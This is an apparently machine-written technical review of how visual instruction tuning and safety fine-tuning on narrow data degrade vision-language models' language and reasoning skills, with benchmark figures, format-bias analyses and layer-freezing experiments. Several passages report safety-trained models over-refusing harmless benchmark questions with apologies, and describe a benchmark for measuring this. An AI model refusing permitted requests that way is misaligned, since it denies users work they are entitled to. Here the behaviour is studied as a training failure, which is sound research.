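# Capability loss from narrow or insufficiently diverse alignment data in multimodal language models

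## How vision-language models are aligned, and what counts as capability loss

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. They then train the combined model on questions and instructions about images, and later on examples of how to respond to harmful requests. All of this later training is alignment in a broad sense, because it is meant to make the model do what people ask within acceptable limits. But after training on a small or uniform set of image questions or safety examples, a VLM can score lower on general knowledge and reasoning than it did before. Researchers call this loss an "alignment tax", or a "safety tax" when the training was for safety.

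### The parts of a model and the order of training

LLaVA, an open VLM described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has a very simple layout. An image encoder, CLIP, turns the picture into a set of feature vectors. A connector multiplies these by a single matrix to make them the same length as word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processes them along with the user's text. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), and later models kept the general plan. Qwen2.5-VL has an encoder, a small connecting network and a language model that starts out as the text-only Qwen2.5. Its image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The language model therefore uses the same weights to process a photograph as to translate French or do algebra,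 and training that changes them for one purpose changes them for the others.

Training starts with language pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Text instruction tuning then turns the model into an assistant. Vicuna 1.5, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama 2. Visual training comes next. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, divides LLaVA's visual training into two stages. In the first, developers update only the connector, using image captions. The language model's weights are unchanged, so its text skills are too. In the second stage, called visual instruction tuning, they update the connector and the language model together on instructions about images. This is the earliest point at which language skills are at risk. Safety fine-tuning or preference training comes last. Preference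 training uses pairs of answers, one marked better, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is the main method discussed here.

Current recipes have more steps in roughly the same order. *LoopVL* (2026) lists language pre-training, visual alignment, a multimodal "mid-training" stage, supervised fine-tuning on 16.81 billion tokens and reinforcement learning on 0.006 billion tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage after supervised fine-tuning that transfers abilities from a stronger teacher model using only text data, followed by reinforcement learning on both text and images. The report presents the text-only stage as a way to transfer capability rather than to repair lost language skills, though it may well repair some of them too.

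### What the training loss leaves out

Most of the training at issue here is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. For one example with image v, instruction x and an answer of T tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the image, the instruction and the answer so far. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to make the total over all examples small. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, write the same quantity for safety training, averaged over the dataset, with each target answer made up of a reasoning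 trace and a final response.

Every term in that sum concerns an answer in the dataset. Suppose the dataset holds photographs of traffic signs, and two sets of weights name the signs equally well, but only one of them can still translate French. Their losses are identical, so the sum doesn't favour the weights that kept the skill.

A skill missing from the alignment data is not necessarily lost. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, work out when a safety update harms reasoning. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of a loss on reasoning tasks, and η the step size. To a first approximation, adding the safety gradient to an update changes reasoning performance by η⟨g_s, g_r⟩. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and reasoning does not suffer, but if they conflict, reasoning gets worse. Whether a missing ability survives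 plain SFT on safety data depends on this overlap, which the training does not measure because it never computes g_r. Mixing in general data (ordinary, harmless examples) adds a gradient similar to g_r, but only for the abilities those examples exercise.

### Measuring a loss, and choosing what to measure from

The definition of capability loss is a subtraction:

Δ = score after training − score before training

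A negative Δ on a general benchmark is a capability loss, whatever its cause. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax on reasoning as the size of the fall, or zero if the score holds or rises. For example, in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard, a safety dataset of images and instructions. The model's score on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, fell from 51.00 to 41.56, a Δ of −9.44 percentage points.

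The term "alignment tax" is older than this research and used to have a broader meaning. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, defines it as the additional cost, of any kind, of making an AI system aligned. The entry lists "safety tax" as a synonym and cites a 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) used the term for the concern that aligned models might perform worse than raw ones. In its tests of models steered by a prompt, small models lost some performance and large ones hardly any. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to measured regressions. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), GPT-3 did worse on some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense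 completion and translation, and mixing pre-training updates back in greatly reduced the drop. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) then treated the tax as a form of forgetting. "Safety tax" became common with large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used it for the reasoning accuracy that such models lose in safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as interchangeable.

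Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" bring. This definition assumes that the tax always occurs, but Ding and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.83 points across five general benchmarks after safety training on their own dataset. Whether a tax exists therefore needs to be measured in each case.

The measured capability loss also depends on the starting model, meaning the model just before the training step under study. Huang and colleagues began with an instruction-tuned model that averaged 40.76% on three reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning training produced s1.1-32B, which averaged 63.40%, and safety training on direct refusals then lowered the average to 32.49%. The loss from safety training is therefore 30.91 points, but the final model is only 8.27 points below the original instruction-tuned model because reasoning training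 had raised the average in between. Published figures do not all use the same reference model. Ouyang and colleagues compared their final model with GPT-3, so their regressions include the effects of everything done after pre-training, while Lin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and measured only the effect of RLHF.

There is no working image model before visual instruction tuning, so image benchmarks can't provide a useful baseline. Only text benchmarks can measure capability loss from this stage, by comparing the language model alone with the finished VLM. Safety fine-tuning starts from a complete VLM, so both text and image benchmarks can measure the loss it causes.

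### Three causes of the same fall

A benchmark question might show a drawing of two 6-ohm resistors in parallel and ask for the total resistance, with the options (A) 3 ohms, (B) 6 ohms, (C) 12 ohms and (D) 36 ohms. Before alignment training, the model answers "A". Afterwards, it might add the two values and answer "C" because its grasp of circuits has weakened. It might instead answer "three ohms", which is correct but scored as wrong because the scoring program looks for a letter. Or it might decline to discuss the picture. All three responses score zero and lower the benchmark average by the same amount.

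Only the weakened grasp of circuits counts as forgetting in the sense used here. The model that writes "three ohms" can still solve the problem but gives the answer in the wrong form. This habit is called format bias when it comes from training on answers that all looked alike. The model that apologizes is over-refusing, which means declining a harmless request, and its reply does not show whether it could have solved the problem. The distinction matters because changing the prompt or scoring rule may recover a correct answer in the wrong format but will not restore lost knowledge of physics.

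In published results, the causes of a drop in benchmark scores are hard to separate. When Ding and colleagues examined the failures of their VLGuard-trained models, most of the responses began with "I'm sorry", which suggests that refusals caused much of the drop. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports that question format affected scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, more than the alignment prompt did. Lin and colleagues call the alignment tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue". They observed that reading comprehension and translation scores kept dropping as RLHF went on, while commonsense scores rose and then dropped. Forgetting would explain that pattern, but the falling scores are not enough to establish it, since a drift in answer style could also lower them.

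### Four ways for a dataset to be narrow

"Narrow" is a loose word for training data, and it covers at least four properties that can occur separately. The examples below are invented.

- Few task types: 50,000 questions, each of which asks how many objects of some kind the picture shows.
- Uniform answers: questions about charts, street scenes and X-rays, every one of which has a single word as its answer.
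- Simple inputs: safety examples in which each harmful picture has a gun or a syringe in the middle of the frame, so that the model never has to consider the picture and the request together.
- Few image sources: varied tasks and varied answers, but only stock photographs from one website, without a single screenshot, scanned form or hand-drawn diagram.

A dataset's size does not determine whether it is narrow in any of these ways. VLGuard, which has about 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples, is narrow in two of them. Ding and colleagues describe its unsafe inputs as mostly simple and its answers to them as mostly plain refusals. The number of sources is not much of a guide either. One collection supplies 77.3% of the fine-tuning tokens in *LoopVL*, but that share alone is little indication of how many tasks or answer styles the training data covers.

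Some evidence from text-only models suggests that the uniformity of answers affects capability loss separately from the amount of data. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B for five passes on each of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 30.91 points with short, fixed reasoning followed by a direct refusal, and by 7.09 points with long written-out reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets drew on different questions, and the model trained on long reasoning gave harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful test questions, compared with 0.8% for the other model. Longer reasoning is also not necessarily more varied. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on R1-ACT, a safety dataset whose reasoning traces all follow one three-step structure. Its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 21.1%, almost as low as the 18.5% it reached after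 training on direct refusals.

### The benchmarks

Eight benchmarks recur in research on VLMs. Six measure general ability, and the other two, MSSBench and MOSSBench, measure whether a model responds sensibly when safety is in question.

| Benchmark | Input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Text | Multiple-choice knowledge questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects |
| MT-Bench | Text | Open-ended requests over two turns, with a strong language model grading the replies from 1 to 10 |
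| MMMU | One or more images | University-level questions in subjects from art to engineering |
| MMStar | One image | Multiple-choice questions that are meant to be unanswerable without the picture |
| MMT-Bench | One or more images | Multiple-choice questions over a very wide range of visual tasks |
| MuirBench | Several images | Questions that require comparing, ordering or combining pictures |
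| MSSBench | One image and a request | The same harmless-sounding request with a picture that makes it safe or one that makes it unsafe |
| MOSSBench | One image and a request | Harmless requests that look risky at first glance, as a test of over-refusal |

MSSBench's scores on safe and unsafe situations need to be read together. When Ding and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B before any added safety training, it scored 99.67% on the safe situations and 2.67% on the unsafe ones, roughly what a model would get by helping with everything. A model that refused everything would score well only on the unsafe situations.

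## How training on simple image questions weakens language skills

Most image question sets used for visual instruction tuning ask what a picture shows, such as the colour of a bus or the number of people waiting for it, while the text instructions used to train chat models also cover reasoning, writing, summarizing and coding. Li, Lin and Pei (2024) argue in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* that this gap in variety and difficulty is a key reason why language skills get worse when a model learns to handle images.

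### Vicuna before and after visual training

Li and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Vicuna-1.5-13B, the language model inside it, on text-only requests. On MT-Bench, Vicuna scored 6.57 out of 10 and LLaVA 5.99. Visual training thus left the 13B model below Vicuna-1.5-7B, a language model about half its size, which scored 6.17. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's reply to one from an older GPT-3 model, the score fell only from 81.4% to 79.3%. The 7B version of LLaVA also lost less on MT-Bench, scoring 5.87 against Vicuna's 6.17. Li and colleagues ran each benchmark once, with 160 samples for MT-Bench, so a change of 0.3 could be partly noise.

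LLaVA's training data already included some text-only conversations. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) counts 40,688 of them among about 665,000 examples, or just 6%. Five sets of image questions make up 47%. Another 24% are longer exchanges that GPT-4 wrote about images, 20% involve locating or describing one region of a picture, and 3% are captions.

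The comparison shows a loss but does not establish its cause. Li and colleagues did not test whether training LLaVA on a more varied mixture would reduce the loss. They also found that preference training on about 5,000 image questions, with no new text data, raised LLaVA's MT-Bench score to 6.73, above Vicuna's, which fits poorly with their explanation.

They also ran MT-Bench with a random photograph before every request, as might happen when a user uploads a picture and then changes the subject. LLaVA-13B scored 5.92, only slightly below its 5.99 without a photograph. (The paper's introduction gives 5.92 as the score without a photograph, which is probably a mistake.) Nearly all of LLaVA's loss therefore occurs even without an image in the context.

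Two older VLMs did much worse in this test. InstructBLIP, which uses Vicuna-7B, scored 4.73, and BLIP-2, which uses Flan-T5, scored 1.93. According to Srivastava and colleagues, InstructBLIP's developers froze the language model and trained only the parts around it, so forgetting can't explain why it scored below the 6.17 that Vicuna-7B gets on plain text. The cause may be the image vectors in the context or the way the model lays out a conversation. A low score with an irrelevant image is therefore not enough to show forgetting. BLIP-2's score is even harder to interpret because Li and colleagues give no text-only score for Flan-T5.

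### Mathematics falls furthest

Later work on stronger language models found larger losses, concentrated in a few skills. In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on seven text benchmarks before and after visual instruction tuning. The biggest drop was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, where Llama 3 fell from 75.6% to 55.2%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it fell from 52.0% to 42.8%. Mistral's losses were smaller, from 40.0% to 34.0% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 48.4% on ARC-Challenge. Scores for reading comprehension and physical commonsense changed by less than 3 points in both models.

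The average over all seven tests hides much of this. Mistral's average fell by only 1.5 points because its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 66.4% to 73.6%. Llama 3 had no such gain to offset its losses, and its average fell by 5.8 points.

Unlike the other six tests, GSM8K required the model to write out its reasoning before the final number. Yu and Ananiadou gave the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and none for the other tests. A model just trained on hundreds of thousands of brief answers about pictures might cut its reasoning short, so the drop in its GSM8K score may reflect some format bias as well as weaker arithmetic.

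Reinforcement learning on images can have a similarly uneven effect. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports that two such methods, including the one it proposes, lowered text-only scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, another mathematics test. The proposed method lowered them less and produced larger gains on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that all three VLMs they tested gained between 5 and 10 points on CommonsenseQA. To find out why, they examined 20 questions per model that the VLM answered correctly and its language model did not. A picture could have supplied the relevant knowledge for 60% of these questions, such as one about where cars usually travel at very high speeds. Images may well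 teach a model some everyday facts, but the analysis has no comparison group. If 60% of all CommonsenseQA questions are about things one can see, the result is little evidence of this. Practice with multiple-choice questions could also explain the gains, because LLaVA-1.5's training data includes about 66,000 examples from a multiple-choice image set.

### Training data or language model

Ratzlaff and colleagues found that the damage also depends on the language model, so narrow data isn't the whole explanation. They compared three VLMs, each built on a language model of about 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 both use Vicuna, but LLaVA-1.6 has a newer training set and takes higher-resolution images. The third model is LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral in place of Vicuna. Mistral got worse on seven of eight text benchmarks, while Vicuna got slightly better on six of the eight with either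 training set. They concluded that the choice of language model matters more than the choice of training set. Because Mistral was better to begin with, they also suggested that stronger models lose more.

Both conclusions rest on very few comparisons. The two training sets, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, are successive versions of one recipe, so the study hardly varied the factor that Li and colleagues blame. A mixture with half text-only examples could have made far more difference.

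The claim that stronger models lose more comes from comparing only two models, Mistral and Vicuna. Llama 3's large losses fit the claim, but a model with a higher starting score also has more points to lose. Under the LLaVA-1.6 recipe, Mistral fell from 39.5% to 32.8% on GSM8K, and Vicuna fell from 20.1% to 16.8%. Mistral lost twice as many points, but each model lost about a sixth of its starting score. Llama 3 lost more than a quarter of its starting score, so having more points to lose doesn't fully explain its decline.

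Srivastava and colleagues trained nine models with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, keeping the training data fixed and varying only the language model. The language models ranged from Pythia with 160 million parameters to Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion. They tested each model on four sets of questions about language and science and on Lambada, the last-word test. Five models lost accuracy on average and four gained. They concluded that language models with earlier instruction tuning show little or no forgetting, probably because text and image instructions are similar.

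Two pairs of models gave opposite results on whether instruction tuning protects language skills during visual training. In the Pythia pair, with 1.4 billion parameters, the plain model lost 2.18 points and the instruction-tuned one gained 1.16. In the Llama 2 pair, the plain model gained 1.84 points and Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version, gained only 0.36. The Pythia result also depends on the models' starting scores. On Lambada, the instruction-tuned model went from 33.8% before visual training to 34.8% afterwards, while the plain model fell from 49.0% to 40.9% but still scored higher.

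Model size doesn't reliably predict how much language skill a model loses either. On Lambada, plain Pythia models lost 12.0 points at 160 million parameters, 5.0 at 1 billion and 9.2 at 2.8 billion. Srivastava and colleagues also cite PaLM-E, an earlier multimodal model from Google. Its 12-billion-parameter version lost 87.3% of its score on language generation tasks, while the 562-billion version, presumably the stronger language model, lost 3.9%.

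Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Three of the groups measured Vicuna-1.5-7B before and after the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe, so one can compare their results. Srivastava and colleagues trained their own copy. All figures are percentages except those for MT-Bench.

| Test | What the model does | Before | After | Change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Writes replies to open requests | 6.17 | 5.87 | −0.30 | Li and colleagues |
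| GSM8K | Works out word problems | 20.10 | 16.67 | −3.43 | Ratzlaff and colleagues |
| Lambada | Supplies a missing last word | 64.35 | 62.31 | −2.04 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | Picks the likeliest continuation | 56.48 | 56.28 | −0.20 | Ratzlaff and colleagues |
| MMLU | Picks an answer to a knowledge question | 48.62 | 49.36 | +0.74 | Ratzlaff and colleagues |
| ARC-Challenge | Picks an answer to a science question | 43.17 | 45.39 | +2.22 | Srivastava and colleagues |
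| CommonsenseQA | Picks an answer about everyday life | 59.86 | 68.32 | +8.46 | Ratzlaff and colleagues |

Vicuna got worse on tasks where it had to generate its own answer, and held level or improved on tasks where it chose among given options. Srivastava and colleagues did not test mathematics or open-ended writing, which largely explains why they saw so little forgetting in Vicuna. Small changes in the table deserve little weight, because the two studies disagree even on the direction of some of them. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Ratzlaff and colleagues recorded a gain of 0.5 points for this pair, while Srivastava and colleagues recorded a loss of 1.2.

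The language model clearly makes a difference, as well as the choice of tests. Mistral lost 6.3 points on HellaSwag, where Vicuna lost almost nothing, and both Mistral's and Llama 3's scores fell on ARC-Challenge, where Vicuna's rose.

The training data also affects how much language ability a model loses. The best evidence comes from another experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, who trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia on the parts of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture one after another and measured the loss in language performance after each. The loss was 0.58 points after the long image conversations and text-only chats. It rose to 12.21 after ordinary image questions, fell to 4.95 after captions and questions about text in images, and ended at 7.70 after the data on image regions. When they moved the conversations and chats to third place, that stage reduced the loss from 11.20 to 6.49, and the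 region data then raised it to 18.24. The language model and the method stayed the same throughout each run, so the swings must come from the data.

This agrees with Li and colleagues' proposal, but there are some caveats. The Pythia model is tiny by current standards and had no instruction tuning. All the text-only chats were in the same portion as the long image conversations, so the experiment can't show which of the two protected the model. Part of the loss also went away during further training on images, which would be odd if the model had simply lost the knowledge.

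The findings are compatible if the training data determines which skills are at risk and the language model determines how well they are retained. None of these studies varied both widely at once, so the relative size of the two effects remains unknown.

### Attempts to broaden the image data

Several groups have built more varied image instructions, mostly to raise image scores. ALLaVA (2024) has about 1.3 million examples in which GPT-4V wrote detailed captions and questions that require reasoning. MMInstruct (2024) has 973,000 instructions from 24 domains, in formats from true-or-false judgements to long answers. COMPACT (2025) generates questions that each combine several basic visual skills, such as recognizing an object, counting and judging position. A model trained on COMPACT data roughly matched one trained on LLaVA-1.5's full mixture while using less than a tenth of the data.

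These projects offer little evidence about whether models retain their language skills. The main results for MMInstruct and COMPACT are scores on image benchmarks. ALLaVA includes a short text-only test, but it mainly compares one VLM with another. Measuring a loss would also require the language model's score before visual training. Broader image data also leaves out some of what Li and colleagues thought was missing. A question that combines counting, colour and position is harder than one about colour alone, but it gives the model no practice in writing an essay or summarizing a report.

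### Whether current models still trail their text-only counterparts

Developers of recent models add far more text to the training data. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the two main stages of multimodal pre-training use about a trillion tokens each. Both include text-only data, and the second has a larger share of it. A third of the roughly 1.2 million supervised fine-tuning examples are text only, compared with 6% in LLaVA-1.5. About half of the long reasoning examples for the "thinking" versions are also text only. The developers also changed how the training loss weights each example, to balance text against images.

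According to the report, the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. The developers made this comparison themselves, and the model differs from earlier ones in too many ways to tell how much the extra text contributed. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to handle images without lowering its language scores overall.

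Independent tests of smaller models are less favourable. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, extracted the language model from each of several released VLMs, ran it on text alone and compared it with a text-only model from the same family. Their main test was IFEval, a set of 541 requests with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required phrase. Every VLM scored below its text-only reference. The last column gives a property of the reference model that Choi and colleagues call Sink Strength.

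| VLM | Text-only reference | IFEval gap (points) | Sink Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | 2.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | 2.36 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | −7.9 | 1.44 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −8.9 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −9.6 | 1.18 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −18.7 | 0.24 |

The failures are often mundane. One model cut a 1,200-word essay short, and another reduced the required phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer". Qwen2.5-VL failed 91 requests that its reference passed, but passed 39 that its reference failed. It scored 14.3 points lower on GSM8K and 9.8 lower on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of very hard science questions. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell much less. The scoring programs for all the reasoning tests look for an answer in a fixed form, so some of the gap may come from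 how the model presents its answers, as with Llama 3 on GSM8K.

Choi and colleagues checked whether images were responsible for the loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a text-only relative of the reference model, matched it on IFEval and beat it by 5.5 points on GSM8K. In a separate experiment, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on images and another on text instructions. The copy trained on text still lost about 5 IFEval points, so further training weakened instruction following somewhat even without images.

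Their explanation for the differences between models lies in the language model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Much of this attention goes to a position near the start of the text that carries little information. Researchers call it an attention sink, because it absorbs attention that would otherwise spread over irrelevant words. Choi and colleagues propose that visual training disturbs the weights that direct attention, and that a model with a weak sink then loses track of the exact wording that strict tests check. They measure the sink before any visual training:

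$$S = \text{median}\,\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here a is the share of attention that goes to the most-attended position, called the sink, and the median runs over attention heads, query positions and roughly the last ten layers. Qwen3-8B's value of 2.36 means the sink typically gets about 91% of the attention, while Olmo-3's value of 0.24 means it gets about 56%. Qwen3 also rescales the vectors inside each attention head to a standard size, and the paper derives a bound showing why this should help. Without the rescaling, a large input can magnify a small change in the weights.

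Sink Strength has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the IFEval gap across the six VLMs, and 0.88 across a wider set of 17. It is less convincing as an explanation of what causes the gap. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, most of the IFEval loss came in the first 1,000 training steps, before the sink had weakened, and the score then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in much more than how it handles attention. Adding the rescaling to a finished Qwen2.5 model before visual training made its results worse.

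These results suggest that the language model strongly affects the size of the gap, whatever the mechanism. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL come from different developers but share a reference model, and their gaps are within a point of each other. The two VLMs with Qwen3-8B as their reference are about 3.5 points apart, so the training recipe also has an effect.

Each gap in the table compares a VLM with a finished text-only model, which may not be the model its developers started from. If they started from a less finished version, the VLM may never have had the skill it appears to have lost. The gap for Qwen3-VL also doesn't contradict its developers' claim, which concerns a much larger model and most benchmarks, not all. The evidence is fairly consistent, though, that open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters still trail text-only models at following exact instructions, and in some cases at mathematics,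 while keeping most of their factual knowledge. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes the loss of language skills as a frequent result of multimodal fine-tuning and proposes using the original language model as a teacher to undo it.

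## How uniform answers spread one format to every task

Format bias could explain part of the losses on MT-Bench and GSM8K, because both tests need long replies and many answers in visual instruction tuning are short.

### Why short answers become a habit

In SFT on image questions, most of what the model has to learn differs from one example to the next. The right answer may be "red" for one photograph, "three" for another and "umbrella" for a third. But if nearly all the answers are one word long, nearly every example also trains the model to end its reply after the first word. This shared effect adds up quickly, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to make one-word answers more likely, whatever the question.

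A toy example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the model stops after one word 5% of the time, and that training adds 3 to the log-odds of stopping there:

$$\log\frac{0.05}{0.95} + 3 \approx 0.06, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.06}} \approx 0.51$$

The chance of stopping is now about 51%, so the loss for the stopping token on a one-word training answer falls from 3.00 to 0.67. If the change applies to all requests, the model also has a 51% chance of stopping after one word when the user wants a long description. The loss doesn't reflect this error if the dataset has no long descriptions.

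If the dataset includes some descriptions, the same blanket change adds 0.67 to the loss on each of them and still subtracts 2.33 on each short answer, so it lowers the average loss until descriptions make up about 78% of the data. But the model can now reach a lower loss by stopping early only when the request calls for a short answer. Even a modest share of long answers therefore provides a training signal for telling the two kinds of request apart, which uniform data lacks.

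A real model has billions of weights and no single one that controls answer length, so experiments are needed to measure how far a learned length carries over to other requests. The same reasoning applies to any uniform answer, including a stock refusal.

### Early cases

He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*, trained a model on one image task after another and looked at how its captions changed. The model first learned to caption ordinary photographs from the Flickr30k dataset. After further training on TextCaps, whose captions mention the writing in a picture, it tended to describe objects as having a word on them even when there was no writing. After training on VQA v2, a set of questions with short answers, its descriptions became too brief. The captions were otherwise roughly correct. The paper gives only one photograph as an example,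 so it doesn't show how common either problem was.

In the same paper, He and colleagues report a similar result for two models trained on Flickr30k captions and then on three sets of image questions. One started from BLIP-2, which had no instruction tuning, and the other from InstructBLIP, which had already learned many tasks together. After all the training, the BLIP-2 model scored 33.43 on captions and the InstructBLIP model scored 79.91. Their scores differed by at most 1.4 points on two of the question sets and by 8.8 points on the third, so most of the difference was in captioning, the only task that needed a full sentence. He and colleagues suggest that the model without earlier instruction tuning had only fitted one dataset at a time and had never learned to follow instructions.

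In these experiments the language model's weights were frozen and only the parts that connect it to the image encoder changed, so format bias can spread without any change to the language model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a plausible reason in *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo*. The image vectors come before the text like a prompt, and a trained prompt can change a model's behaviour drastically. A connector trained only on short answers may learn to produce vectors that act like an instruction to be brief.

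Chen, Liu and colleagues called the general problem the "multi-modal alignment tax". They defined it as the language model's score minus the VLM's score, summed over a set of tasks, so a positive number means a loss. They were mainly concerned with style. InstructBLIP led many benchmarks at the time but came second to last in a public ranking based on users' votes, which Chen, Liu and colleagues blamed on training with terse dataset labels. Multimodal-GPT, which also learned from unedited labels, came last. But they also note that its developers had removed the datasets with short answers, so brevity can't fully explain its ranking.

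### Counting turns up in captions

The most detailed study of the problem is by Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*. They taught VLMs five skills in sequence, with one pass through each dataset and no examples from earlier stages mixed in. In the default order, the skills were:

- recognizing bird species, with a letter as the answer (5,994 examples)
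- counting objects (36,140)
- answering medical questions about images (19,654)
- reading text in photographs (34,602)
- telling the time from a clock face (11,520)

After each stage they tested the model on eight benchmarks not used in training, covering diagrams, charts, documents, science questions and general image understanding.

LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, averaged 76.4% on the eight benchmarks before all of its weights were trained on the five tasks in sequence. Its average was 76.5% after the bird task and fell to 62.7% after counting. It rose to 73.9% after the medical questions, although pathology images don't teach a model to read charts. It was 74.1% after text reading and fell to 65.5% after clock reading, where every answer is a time such as 3:45. Both large drops followed training on answers that were nearly all numbers.

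Before training, the model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After training on counting, a version in which only the language model had changed began its captions with phrases like "There are 2 boots". It still recognized the boots but treated a request for a description as a request for a count. After training on the medical questions, it returned to ordinary captions.

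Zhu and colleagues measured this drift on 100 images. As the model wrote each caption, they recorded the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "3" or "two", at every position:

$$\text{number bias} = \text{mean over captions and positions of } \max_{v \in C}\, p(v \mid \text{image, caption so far})$$

Here C is the set of number tokens. The bias rose sharply during counting training and fell during the medical stage, as benchmark scores recovered. Across training steps and methods, the rank correlation between the bias and the benchmark average was −0.84. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because both quantities change during training and would correlate even if neither caused the other.

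The score recovered to 2.5 points below its starting level. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the medical questions introduced a smaller format bias, but they did not measure it. Some real forgetting could also explain the gap. Still, most of the points lost after training on counting came back without any practice on the affected tasks, which bears on whether the model had lost the ability at all.

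### Which layers to train

Zhu and colleagues also varied which parts of the model they trained. In each layer of the language model, a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms what self-attention has gathered:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\right)$$

The gate and up matrices detect features in the input x, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies the results element by element. The down matrix writes the product back into the running state that the model uses to predict the next token. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if forgetting is mostly a shift towards certain output tokens, freezing the down matrix should prevent much of it.

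In the table, "learned" is the average gain on each skill right after training on it, and "lost" is the change on the eight benchmarks after training on all five skills. All figures are in points. The LLaVA-OneVision figures are averages over three skill orders, while the figures for the other two models come from the default order only.

| Parts trained | LLaVA-OneVision learned / lost | LLaVA-NeXT learned / lost | Qwen2.5-VL learned / lost |
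|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 / −27.4 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| MLP only | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP, down matrix frozen | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Self-attention only | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

Freezing the down matrix cut LLaVA-OneVision's loss from 15.7 points to 2.1 and barely reduced how much it learned. Training only self-attention preserved benchmark performance even better, but the model learned less. These figures also depend on the order of the skills. Training all of LLaVA-OneVision lowered its performance by 10.9 points in the default order, compared with 27.4 on average. One of the other two orders ends with counting, so the model has no later stage in which to recover.

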